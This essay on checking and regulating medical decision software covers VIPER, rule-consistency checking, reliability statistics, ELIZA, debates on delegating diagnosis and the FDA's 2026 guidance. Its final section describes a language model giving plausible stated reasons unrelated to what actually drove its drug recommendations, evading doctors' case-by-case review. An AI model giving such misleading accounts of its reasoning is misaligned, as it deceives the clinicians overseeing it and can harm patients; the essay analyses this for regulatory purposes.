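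The paper provoked angry letters, which the journal printed as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. One critic quoted by MacKenzie objected that a general election does not decide whether a theorem is correct. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of mathematical methods in programming, called the paper a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages, but he agreed that long formal proofs convince nobody and wanted short proofs that people could understand. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, who used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, argued that a person checking such a long proof by hand was more likely to make a mistake than the machine was.

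VIPER provides some evidence for both human and machine checking. Cullyer did the proof by hand, and Cohn found mistakes in it by using a machine. But a person reading the description found the swapped line names, which the machine had accepted. This suggests that machines are better at checking the steps of a proof, but that people are still needed to check the description the proof is about.

De Millo and colleagues were also too pessimistic in predicting that no verifier would ever pass a real program. By 1988 the firm that reviewed VIPER had a proved microprocessor design, the FM8502, and a proved assembler and compiler for it. In 2009 an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Such projects are still expensive and rare. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, recounts that when an editor chose the 1979 paper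 for a collection of classics, one of the editor's colleagues complained of its "polemical overreach".

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a more fundamental objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but that no deduction can guarantee the physical events a program causes when it runs on a computer. Kershaw, VIPER's project leader, accepted this in his foreword to the NASA review. He wrote that chips wear out and break down, and that his team had put almost as much effort into guarding against that as into the correctness of the design.

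Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, is much less sympathetic. Anyone who verifies a secure system has to assume, for example, that nobody can break the encryption. Paulson thinks each such assumption needs attention, but not necessarily a proof. This seems the better account of what engineers do. Fetzer showed that a proof cannot guarantee how a machine will behave, but proving that the design is right if the hardware works still removes one source of failure. Calculations for a bridge are useful in the same way, even though they depend on the steel being as strong as the supplier promised.

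### Checking the rules of an advice program

An expert system is harder to prove correct than a chip because there is usually no separate specification to prove it against. MYCIN's rules, for example, were the only precise statement of what the program should advise. But a computer can still check the rules against each other. In 1982, Motoi Suwa, Carlisle Scott and Edward Shortliffe described a program that did this for ONCOCIN, Stanford's chemotherapy adviser. It collected the rules that set a particular value, such as a drug dose, listed every combination of the conditions they mentioned, and looked for combinations in which the rules conflicted or none applied.

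Suppose that the dose of a drug depends on two blood counts, white cells and platelets, and that the knowledge base holds four invented rules:

- Rule 1: IF white cells are normal AND platelets are normal, THEN give the full dose.
- Rule 2: IF white cells are low AND platelets are normal, THEN give 75% of the dose.
- Rule 3: IF white cells are low AND platelets are normal, THEN give 50% of the dose.
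- Rule 4: IF white cells are low AND platelets are low, THEN give the full dose.

Two conditions with two values each allow four combinations.

| White cells | Platelets | Rules that apply | Checker's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 1 | No problem |
| Low | Normal | 2 and 3 | Conflict |
| Normal | Low | None | Missing rule |
| Low | Low | 4 | No problem |

The conflict and the gap are obvious here, but in a knowledge base of several hundred rules, different doctors might have written the two conflicting rules months apart. An oncologist could delete Rule 3 and add a rule giving 75% of the dose when only the platelets are low. The checker would then find nothing wrong.

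Rule 4, the most dangerous of the four, would still be there. This drug damages the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, so a patient with both counts low should get less of it or none. The checker has no information about bone marrow and treats "full dose" as just a value, which exactly one rule supplies.

Someone could add to the checker the principle that the dose must never rise when a blood count falls. It would then catch Rule 4, since a patient with one low count gets 75% and a patient with two gets 100%. But a specialist has to think of the principle first. If the kidneys clear the drug, the dose should also depend on how well they work, but no rule mentions kidneys. The checker builds its table only from conditions that appear in the rules, so it could not report this omission, just as checking all sixteen combinations could not reveal that the urinary program ignored pregnancy.

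### What a run of successes shows

Trying the program on patients can reveal a false rule or a missing condition, but only if the test includes patients whose cases expose the error. A test that finds no errors is more reassuring the more patients it includes.

Suppose that a program fails in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it succeeds in one case is 1 − p, and the chance that it succeeds in n independent cases in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often treat a value of p as ruled out if it would have given the observed run of successes less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the one for which

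(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so that p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very close to 3/n.

| Successes in a row | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

MYCIN missed no treatable organism in its ten test cases, but a program that missed a treatable organism in 25% of such cases would still have had about a 6% chance of missing none in ten.

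The formula also assumes that the test cases resemble those the program will later be used on and that somebody can recognise a failure. The second assumption is doubtful in medicine, where MYCIN's evaluators often disagreed about the same prescription. The count applies to only one version of the program, so if the developers change a rule after case 900, the first 900 successes are evidence only about the old version, unless the developers can show that the change could not have affected those cases.

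About 3,000 cases without a failure would be enough to show that a program fails in fewer than one case in a thousand. A trial of that size is feasible for a hospital program, and the Leeds team's largest study had more than five times as many patients. Testing an aircraft computer this way would take far too long. Ricky Butler, who monitored the VIPER review for NASA, and his colleague George Finelli considered a computer allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Demonstrating that reliability by testing would take more than a million years with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000 running side by side.

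Butler and Finelli argued that using several separately written programs would not avoid impossibly long testing, because confirming that the programs failed independently at very low failure rates would take just as long. If their failures were independent, three programs that each failed on one flight in a thousand would all fail on the same flight only once in a billion flights. But experiments had shown that different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

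Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different method. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for t hours without failing. On their assumptions, the probability that it will survive another x hours is

t ÷ (t + x)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of surviving ten more, but only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. To be reasonably sure that it will run for a billion hours without failing, an observer must either watch it for about that long or be almost convinced of its reliability before the test starts.

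A proof could supply some of that initial conviction, but not nearly enough on its own. The proof might concern the wrong specification, and the final confidence cannot be higher than the confidence that the specification is right. After Cohn found errors in two of VIPER's descriptions, nobody could sensibly have put the chance of another as low as one in a billion.

### Proofs written by AI

By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, sometimes with arguments too long to read comfortably. They can write such proofs in the language of Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Lean applies the same rules whether the author is a famous mathematician or a language model that often makes things up.

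Cohn partly foresaw this when she described a proposal by the computer scientist Keith Hanna that researchers agree on a standard format for proofs, so that a machine at one site could check a proof produced at another. Checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one, and a checker can be small enough for specialists to examine thoroughly. Lean therefore makes it much less of a problem that nobody reads long formal proofs. People no longer have to read a proof to find out whether the theorem is true, though they may still want to read it to understand why.

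They do have to read the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses, and any extra assumptions (Lean can list these). This is often manageable for a famous conjecture, because many specialists know what the statement should be and will notice if it is too weak. Hospital software has no similar group of specialists to check its specification.

Suppose a hospital wants proof that a program never advises more than the maximum dose of a drug. An engineer writes the requirement as "the maximum minus the advised dose is never less than zero" and defines doses in Lean as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so if the maximum is 50 milligrams and the program advises 80, then 50 − 80 is 0. The requirement is therefore true for every dose, including fatal ones. An AI system could prove it in one line, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.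 An engineer who knew how Lean subtracts might notice the mistake, but a doctor would probably see only that the program had passed.

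## The 1990 dispute over diagnosis without doctors

Proofs and field tests can show how well a program performs, but not whether people should let it make decisions. In 1990 James Mazoué and Randolph Miller disagreed about whether doctors should hand over medical diagnosis to programs. Mazoué thought doctors might one day have a duty to give up the task. Miller, who had helped build INTERNIST-1, thought it should stay with them. A program with no medical knowledge had prompted a similar dispute among computer scientists in the 1970s.

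### What ELIZA did with a sentence

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's words into questions. As in an expert system, the script was separate from the program that applied it, so a new script could change the subject or language of the conversation.

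Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained the mechanism with the sentence "It seems that you hate me":

1. The program scans the sentence from left to right and finds "you", which is on its list of keywords.
2. It tries a template stored under that keyword: any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". The sentence fits, and splits into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. A rule attached to the template inserts the third piece into a stock phrase.
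4. The terminal types "What makes you think I hate you".

The program only copies the word "hate". If the user had typed "It seems that you blorp me", the same rule would have produced "What makes you think I blorp you". When ELIZA found no keyword, it used an all-purpose remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier. In the conversation Weizenbaum published, a woman thinking about her father types only "Bullies", and the program connects it with her earlier statement that her boyfriend made her come. ELIZA almost certainly produced this response, which looks like the most perceptive in the conversation, because it had no rule for "Bullies".

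Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem ignorant without losing the patient's confidence. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, so they read understanding into its replies.

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months. By his accounts, she typed in a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room (Eliza Archaeology, *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, 2024). He concluded that even short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The story is weak evidence for that, since she may only have wanted to type something personal without her employer reading it. The published conversation is also an unreliable record, because Eliza Archaeology found an earlier version with different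 wording in MIT's archives. The program's mechanism is easier to check, because Lane, Hay and colleagues found an original printout in Weizenbaum's papers and got the program running again (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025).

### Weizenbaum on tasks that demand wisdom

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that people should not let computers make certain decisions, however capable computers became. In the central passage, quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), he accepted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and that some might be correct, but wrote that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

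Weizenbaum defended this view against John McCarthy, who had reviewed his book harshly. McCarthy saw no objection to psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that one has to consider the harm a cure does. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. He also thought a computer's intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns, because a computer does not learn about the world as a person does.

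Weizenbaum's use of "now" in the passage on wisdom suggests that people could hand over such tasks if computers became wise. But in the same passage he wrote that computers would "always and necessarily" decide on bases that no human being should accept, which rules this out permanently. A permanent ban needs much stronger support than a temporary one, and his main evidence for it was a prediction about how patients would come to see themselves.

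Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's developers, reduced the book to an informal argument. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, gave it two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot describe every aspect of human experience.
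3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan replied that the first premise is hard to apply, since treating people as anonymous is desirable in an election, for example. He took more seriously Weizenbaum's fear that doctors and managers would stop feeling responsible for decisions made by programs that nobody understood. Weizenbaum had warned in 1972 that people would then have no basis for challenging "what the machine says" (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). Buchanan saw this as a problem for designers and wanted programs to show their reasoning and limitations, so that users could accept responsibility for acting on the output. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands showed its reasoning quite well, but the program gave users little idea of its limits.

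### Moor's reply: competence is a matter of evidence

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) separated what a computer can do well from what people should let it do. He held that only evidence could settle the first question, and that the kind of evidence needed depends on the decision. A long record of winning bets on horses shows competence even if the bettor cannot explain a single choice, because each bet clearly wins or loses. But nobody can count how many of a professor's grades are correct, so one has to look at the reasons for them. Moor put MYCIN's advice closer to the grades, because experts disagree about treatment, and he thought it helpful that a doctor could inspect the program's reasons.

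Moor then addressed Weizenbaum's claim that a computer's bases for deciding must always be unacceptable. He argued that an outsider may lack information about a community, but an informed outsider can still judge well. Similarly, a computer never has a bacterial infection but may be very good at deciding how to treat one. If by "bases" Weizenbaum meant the reasons a computer could give, he had not shown that those reasons would always be worse than a judge's or a psychiatrist's.

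ELIZA shows a weakness in this test. Reasons are evidence of competence only if they reflect how the program reached its decision. MYCIN's did, but another program might give persuasive reasons unrelated to its decisions, and an observer as generous as ELIZA's users would judge it competent. Moor also did not address how machine therapy affects the way patients see themselves, although researchers could in principle study that too.

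On what people should let computers do, Moor considered three tempting rules and rejected all of them:

| Proposed rule: computers should never make a decision that… | Moor's counterexample |
|---|---|
| people want to make | A program might make certain medical decisions so much better than people that it saved many lives |
| people can make more competently | Some work is so dull or dangerous that it is better to spare people from it, even if the decisions are somewhat worse |
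| people cannot override | Computers might drive more safely than people, with accidents soaring whenever people took over |

The third counterexample matters most for oversight, since it suggests that a right to overrule a program can lead to deaths. Moor reserved for people only the decisions about basic goals and values, such as promoting life and reducing suffering, because people judge all other decisions by those goals and values. He also thought that people remain responsible after they hand a task to a computer, and that they have to keep asking how anyone knows the computer is competent and why it is better to use it than a person. He warned that economic pressure would tempt them to stop asking.

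### Who should use a medical program

By the mid-1980s doctors had actual programs to consider. Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985), in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs*, asked when it was appropriate to use one, who should use it and how, what its legal status was, and how anyone could tell it was safe. They wrote that there were few if any definitive answers.

Miller later helped to write a textbook chapter that proposes some. Goodman, Cushman and Miller (2014), in *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics*, set out three rules for programs that support medical decisions:

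- Clinics should use a program only after an evaluation has shown that it does its intended job at an acceptable cost in time and money.
- Most users should be health professionals whose licence, training and experience qualify them to deal with the question at hand, and the program should supplement their decisions without replacing them.
- Users should first have adequate training, which includes reading the evaluations of the program.

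The 1985 article had listed many possible users, including physicians, nurses, students, patients and government evaluators. Goodman and colleagues found it fairly uncontroversial for students to learn from an accurate program, but were less sure that patients should use one to diagnose themselves or that administrators should use one to judge doctors.

The 1985 article also raised legal concerns about companies that sell programs directly to patients, especially programs that give advice about an individual. An injured patient can sue for negligence, which requires showing that somebody failed to take reasonable care, or under strict product liability, where it can be enough to show that the product was defective. A licensed doctor who reviews the advice may share the blame for a mistake, but a patient using the program at home has no doctor to check it.

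According to Goodman and colleagues, developers also have a duty to put patients' welfare before profit and fame, and to keep a knowledge base up to date even when designing a better one is more interesting. MYCIN's outdated advice on drugs shows why knowledge bases need updating.

Goodman and colleagues wanted clinicians who used the program to be qualified enough to recognise its mistakes. If hospitals applied this rule strictly, they would keep the program from many of the less experienced doctors it could help most.

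### Mazoué's challenge and Miller's defence

Most people in the field agreed in 1990 that diagnostic programs could be useful aids but could not replace human diagnosticians. This was the "Standard View". Mazoué disputed it, and proposed "human-assisted computer diagnosis", in which the doctor would become the assistant. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human diagnosticians make many kinds of error.
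2. Collecting findings from a patient and working out a diagnosis from them are independent tasks, so a person can do the first and a program the second.
3. Programs have made enough progress that they may come to diagnose more accurately than physicians and be practical to use.
4. Patients should get the most accurate diagnosis that is practically available.
5. If such programs arrive, it will therefore be unethical to keep the physician's traditional role in diagnosis.

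Miller replied in defence of the Standard View:

1. Diagnosis is more than attaching the name of a disease to a list of findings. It is a process that includes gathering the findings, interpreting them and understanding the patient.
2. Carrying out this process efficiently and ethically requires broad knowledge of people as well as of diseases.
3. Existing programs do not have that knowledge.
4. Programs can therefore assist a diagnostician but cannot replace one.

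The main disagreement is over Mazoué's second premise. A doctor asks about a recent journey because she already suspects malaria, so she does some of the diagnostic reasoning while she is still collecting findings. Judging whether an abdomen is tender also takes skill, as the Leeds doctors found. But the connection between collecting findings and diagnosing does not prove that a person must do both. INTERNIST-1 selected its own questions, although somebody had to examine the patient and type in the answers.

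Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "diagnosis". *Diagnosis, misdiagnosis, lucky guess, hearsay, and more* proposes that a program makes a diagnosis if it takes in a description of the patient, draws a conclusion from it and produces a statement about the patient's disease. By that definition, even a relative who worked through the program's steps by hand would have made a diagnosis. Miller used the word for the whole process of looking after somebody whose illness is unclear. Both uses are reasonable, and neither settles who should do each part of the work.

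Miller's third premise was sound in 1990, and the mediocre results of four commercial programs a few years later supported it. But it described the technology of the time. A current language model can interview a patient in ordinary language and change its questions as it goes, so the premise is now much weaker. Goodman and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that people might not always be better at these tasks and that researchers must keep testing whether they are.

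Miller preferred to test whether doctors do better with a program than without it. That test could not have settled the dispute because it left out the arrangement Mazoué proposed, in which someone collects the findings and the program draws the conclusion. A trial would need to compare doctors alone, doctors with the program, and Mazoué's arrangement.

Specialists still disagree along similar lines. One geneticist interviewed for *Democratising or disrupting diagnosis?* expected software to make "an absolutely certain diagnosis" of rare diseases from an ordinary photograph of a face. Another called it a tool that would make experts more accurate by picking out patterns they cannot see. Most interviewees wanted to keep human expertise involved, at least in the short to medium term.

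### Which reasons for review would survive a better program

The Standard View combines several reasons for having a doctor review a program's advice, and more accurate programs would weaken some of these reasons more than others.

One reason to keep a doctor involved is that the doctor may know something nobody entered into the program, such as a patient's pregnancy. This reason weakens as programs become able to get the same information by reading the patient's record or asking the right questions. Accuracy on prepared summaries does not show that a program can do this, because whoever wrote the summary had already decided what was relevant.

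A doctor who reviews a program's diagnoses can correct its errors, but she can also overrule diagnoses that were right. Suppose the program is right in 92 of 100 cases and the doctor corrects four of its eight errors. If she also overrules two of the correct diagnoses, 94 of the final diagnoses are right. If she overrules six, only 90 are right, which is fewer than the program got right alone.

In general, let e be the share of cases the program gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct diagnoses that she wrongly overrules. If all mistakes are equally harmful, review improves the results only when

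e × c > (1 − e) × w

If a doctor corrects half of the program's errors and the program is wrong in 8% of cases, she can overrule up to 4.3% of its correct diagnoses before her review does more harm than good. If the error rate falls to 1%, the limit is 0.5%. As the program becomes more accurate, the reviewer must therefore be better at telling its errors from its correct diagnoses, and at some point few doctors will be good enough. Experiments are needed to measure how well doctors can do this.

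The calculation also shows a gap in Mazoué's argument. He compared programs with physicians, but a program could be more accurate than any physician and still do better with a physician checking it. Removing the physician is justified only if the program alone does at least as well as the two together.

Greater accuracy does not make a program answerable for its mistakes. Moor observed that nobody can sue a computer. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued in 1992 that computers cannot be morally responsible because they have no intentions. They said designers should not build systems that obscure the responsibility of the people involved, and they also worried that a program meant only to advise could end up making the decisions if hospital staff got used to following it. Snapper (1997) argued instead that society would gain more from such machines if people attributed some responsibility and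 duty to them. It is hard to see how this would help an injured patient, who would still need a person or an organisation to pay compensation.

But somebody can be responsible without reviewing every case. A hospital is responsible for its laboratory equipment, although no doctor repeats each blood test. The philosopher Arthur Kuflik argued similarly in 1999 that people can reasonably defer to a computer with greater expertise, as they do to a human expert, provided that they keep what he called background oversight. They must check from time to time that the computer is still doing what they authorised it to do, and be ready to withdraw its authority. The argument from responsibility therefore still holds as programs improve, but it supports regular checks on the program more than a doctor's signature on each diagnosis.

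Suppose, using invented figures, that a man with throat cancer can have an operation that gives him a 90% chance of surviving but takes away his voice, or radiotherapy that preserves his voice but gives him an 80% chance. If he values life with his voice at 1, life without it at v, and death at 0, the operation is worth 0.9 × v to him and radiotherapy is worth 0.8, so the operation is better for him only if v is above about 0.89. A perfect program could supply the two probabilities, but v depends on how much he cares about speaking.

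This reason holds even if the program is accurate, and it agrees with Moor's view that people should set the basic values. But it supports the patient's authority more than the doctor's, because the doctor's own preference about speech is no better a guide than the program's. *The ethics of shared medical decision making without computational support* (2021) proposes that the patient supply the preferences and the physician the medical knowledge, while a computer combines the two. Under this proposal, physicians should neither decide alone nor push the decision onto the patient in the name of "informed consent".

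Doctors who stop diagnosing may lose the ability to notice when a program goes wrong, or to take over when it is unavailable. This reason to keep doctors diagnosing grows stronger as programs improve, because doctors will have less practice and see fewer errors. Kuflik warned that if people lose touch with the experience on which a program was based, relying on it makes their fallibility worse. Still, it would be odd to give patients less accurate diagnoses just to keep doctors in practice. Hospitals could have doctors diagnose some cases before seeing the program's answer, or train doctors on old cases.

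Miller's broader idea of diagnosis also includes what the doctor does once the diagnosis is known. Goodman and colleagues pointed out that a doctor cannot just tell patients they have cancer or HIV and hand over a prescription. She has to explain what the diagnosis means and offer comfort and, where appropriate, hope. This may remain a job for people, as Weizenbaum would have wished, but a doctor can do it without having made the diagnosis herself. *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* describes a similar future for prognosis, in which software identifies people at risk and the physician finds them, informs them and discusses what they can do.

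### Deferring to a program as to an expert

A doctor who cannot follow a program's reasoning might still be justified in accepting its conclusion, just as patients often accept a doctor's conclusion without following the reasoning. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, used that comparison to defend some uses of opaque AI, whose reasoning people cannot follow.

Ross started from the philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 argument that a layperson can have good reason to believe an expert without being able to assess the expert's evidence. A patient, for example, would need years of medical training to judge a doctor's evidence. On Ross's account, she can reasonably defer because institutions license doctors and can revoke their licences, and because many independently trained experts tend to reach the same opinion. These reasons don't depend on the expert being human, so similar institutions might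 one day vouch for an AI system.

Ross accepted opaque AI in important decisions only if no transparent method would do the job equally well, and if the expected benefit outweighed both the harm from failure and the harm from leaving the task undone. Ross also wanted people to stay involved, to make value judgements about particular cases and watch for biased results. The first condition may be hard to meet. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Ross quotes, wrote in 2019 that she had not yet come across a high-stakes decision that required a completely opaque model.

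The best objection is that the institutions that make deference reasonable hardly exist for AI. Ross concedes that people's experience with opaque AI is short and "checkered", and that there may be too few independent systems to compare. Agreement between models is weak evidence if they learned from much the same data, just as separately written programs often fail on the same difficult inputs. Ross suggests that a model's many rounds of training might stand in for a long history. This is unconvincing because each round usually goes over the same examples, whereas a doctor treats new patients over years of practice, and other people can see the outcomes.

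The examiners who license doctors are doctors themselves and can ask a candidate to justify a diagnosis, but they have to judge an opaque system mainly by its results. By Moor's standard, results are enough when the right answer eventually becomes clear, as it does when a surgeon removes an appendix and finds out whether it was inflamed. They are much less satisfactory for judging a choice of antibiotics, on which MYCIN's evaluators often disagreed.

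## The American rule for software whose advice a doctor can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include programs that help diagnose or treat disease. Since the 1980s, one reason for not regulating such a program has been that a competent professional can check its advice before it affects the patient. Much medical software that no regulator has examined therefore depends indirectly on the institutions that license doctors.

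### From competent intervention to local oversight

The FDA drafted its first policy on medical software in 1987 and revised it in 1989. The draft exempted some programs if they allowed for "competent human intervention", meaning that a qualified person could apply their own judgement to the output before it affected a patient's health. *Genetic database software as medical devices* (Thorogood, Touré and colleagues, 2018) discusses the phrase.

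This test depended more on the person than on the program. MYCIN and the Leeds program would probably both have passed because a doctor reviewed the output of each, even though MYCIN gave the doctor much more information for the review.

The FDA withdrew the draft in 2005, after medical software had multiplied and grown more complex and the draft no longer addressed all the issues (FDA, 2019).

In 1996, while the draft was still in place, the FDA invited discussion of how to regulate clinical software. Several professional bodies, including those of medical informatics specialists, nurses and librarians, responded with a joint proposal. Miller and Gardner (1997), in *Recommendations for Responsible Monitoring and Regulation of Clinical Software Systems*, described four categories of risk and four corresponding levels of monitoring and regulation. Randolph Miller, the first author, had worked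 on INTERNIST-1. The group wanted hospitals to oversee their own software and developers to adopt a code of good business practice. It wanted the FDA to exempt most programs and concentrate on those that posed the highest risk and left little room for competent human intervention. One argument was that the agency's budget limited how many systems it could regulate well.

Local oversight would have suited the Leeds program, whose accuracy fell sharply in other hospitals. A national regulator that approved the program on the results from Leeds would have missed this drop, but a hospital would have found it by checking the program on its own patients. However, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026), a white paper from a society of surgeons, warns that many hospitals probably lack the money and technical staff to set up their own oversight.

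### The four criteria of the Cures Act

Congress turned the idea into law in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. Two years earlier, US agencies had concluded in the *FDASIA Health IT Report* (2014) that regulation should not be the first approach to health software, and had put most decision support outside the category of medical devices. Under the Act, whose text appears in FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024), decision support is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

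- Inputs: it is not meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- Information: it is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
- Recommendation: it is meant to support a health professional, or give her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
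- Review: it is meant to let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient.

The 1980s test required only that a competent person see the software's output, but the review criterion also requires the software to give that person something to check. A program that advises patients directly cannot qualify, however well it explains its advice.

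All four criteria concern what the developer intends. Developers generally judge for themselves whether their software meets the criteria, and if they decide it does, they can start selling it without asking the FDA.

The Act does not mention how dangerous a mistake would be. In a 2019 draft, the FDA proposed accounting for risk with a grid, described in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*. The grid combined the seriousness of the patient's condition, the importance of the software's information, and whether the user was a professional or a patient. The final 2022 guidance did not use it. As a result, software that ranks chemotherapy drugs can escape regulation on the same terms as software that lists hay fever remedies, and the FDA gives both as examples.

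### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The final guidance, FDA (2022), interpreted the recommendation criterion strictly. Software failed it if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, produced a risk score for a particular disease, or supported an urgent decision. The agency's reason was automation bias. It thought doctors were more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information, especially when urgency left them no time to do so.

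The FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January. The table compares the 2022 text with the version now in force, FDA (2026).

| Subject | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the recommendation criterion | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
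| Risk scores | Fail the recommendation criterion | The FDA deleted this statement and does not intend to enforce the rules for some scores, such as a patient's future risk of heart trouble |
| Urgent decisions | Fail both the recommendation and the review criteria | The general rule now appears only under the review criterion, though many examples still cite both |
| Information about the patient | What professionals and patients normally discuss when making a decision | Can include other information if accepted sources support its relevance |
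| Repeated measurements | Count as a "pattern", which fails the inputs criterion | The same, but routine readings taken at separate visits generally do not count |
| Explaining the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user, with the most relevant information first |
| Automation bias | Discussed under the recommendation criterion, with a warning about single answers | Discussed under the review criterion, without that warning |

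The correction of 29 January deleted a leftover reference to urgent decisions, probably the one that two lawyers, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), had noted three weeks earlier in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They also pointed out that moving the rule on urgency made no practical difference, because software has to meet all four criteria and urgent software still fails one.

The change on single recommendations matters more. It had a good argument behind it, since the old rule gave developers a reason to add inferior drugs to a list just to avoid regulation. But the FDA did not say that single recommendations no longer cause automation bias. It also chose not to enforce the rules for such software, rather than declare that the software meets the criterion. The programs therefore remain devices in law, and the agency can reverse that decision.

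The new boundaries are also hard to apply. A program that predicts heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can go on sale without review, but the same program needs review if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger could not tell how short the time frame must be before a program needs review.

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and the agency issued it without first asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger wondered whether the FDA had put innovation ahead of patients' safety, particularly for risk scores that nobody has properly validated. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) is calmer and points out that many existing policies remain. Both are right, because the four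 criteria are the same as in 2016, but a developer can now sell an unreviewed program that gives a doctor a single answer.

### MYCIN under the current rule

Suppose that a company wanted to sell MYCIN today to advise on meningitis.

MYCIN would meet the inputs criterion, because a doctor typed in the laboratory's results and the program never analysed a sample. By contrast, the FDA's list of devices includes software that diagnoses tuberculous or viral meningitis in children from measurements of light passed through spinal fluid. MYCIN would probably meet the information criterion too, although its rules came from specialists' judgement and a strict reader might ask which accepted sources supported them.

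MYCIN would have more trouble with the recommendation criterion. It advised a particular drug or combination, so it would have failed in 2022. The 2026 guidance gives an example of software much like MYCIN, which recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules against that program. But this exception applies only when a single option is clinically appropriate, and MYCIN's evaluators often disagreed about which treatments were appropriate. The company could avoid the problem by having MYCIN display a ranked list of treatments.

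MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands go some way toward meeting the review criterion. The FDA recommends that software or its labelling also cover such things as the patients it is meant for, the data behind it, the results of validation studies, and any information missing for the patient in question. The company could print most of this in a manual, and much of it would be the kind of disclosure that Bundy and Clutterbuck wanted from sellers in 1985.

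MYCIN would still fail the review criterion because meningitis is urgent, and the bacterial form can kill within a day. The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. This seems right for MYCIN. Its consultations were slow, and a doctor with a deteriorating patient would not have wanted to then read through the rules behind its advice. MYCIN would therefore be a device despite its explanations.

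ONCOCIN, Stanford's chemotherapy program, has a better case under the rule because its patients came for planned visits and the doctor could compare the recommended dose with the written protocol. If the protocol allowed only one dose, the 2026 policy on single recommendations would seem to cover the program.

### When the stated reason is not the cause

Unlike MYCIN's explanations, a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its recommendation. Whether such a model can meet the review criterion depends on what "basis" means.

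Suppose a hospital buys a language model to help choose drugs for diabetes, which is rarely an urgent decision. The model recommends drug A for a woman with weak kidneys, giving her kidneys as the reason and citing a guideline. The doctor reads the guideline, which allows either drug A or drug B for such patients. If "basis" means evidence that supports the recommendation, the doctor has reviewed the basis, and drug A is an acceptable choice whatever caused the model to recommend it.

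But suppose the model chose A because that name appears more often in the text it learned from. It may also recommend A for the next patient, for whom B would be somewhat better, and give a different plausible reason. A doctor who checks each case separately could find an acceptable reason every time and never notice that the model favours A. A specialist who found a bad rule in MYCIN could correct it for every later patient, but rejecting a reason that a language model gives does not remove whatever caused the answer.

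In one FDA example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the review criterion partly because the doctor cannot tell which key variables influenced its recommendations. This suggests that "basis" means the actual influences. If so, a model that misreports them should fail too. But the FDA also lets developers describe their method in general terms, such as "AI/ML techniques", which suggests a looser meaning. Thorogood and colleagues had already recognised in 2018 that opaque algorithms weaken the argument for an exemption based on human review.

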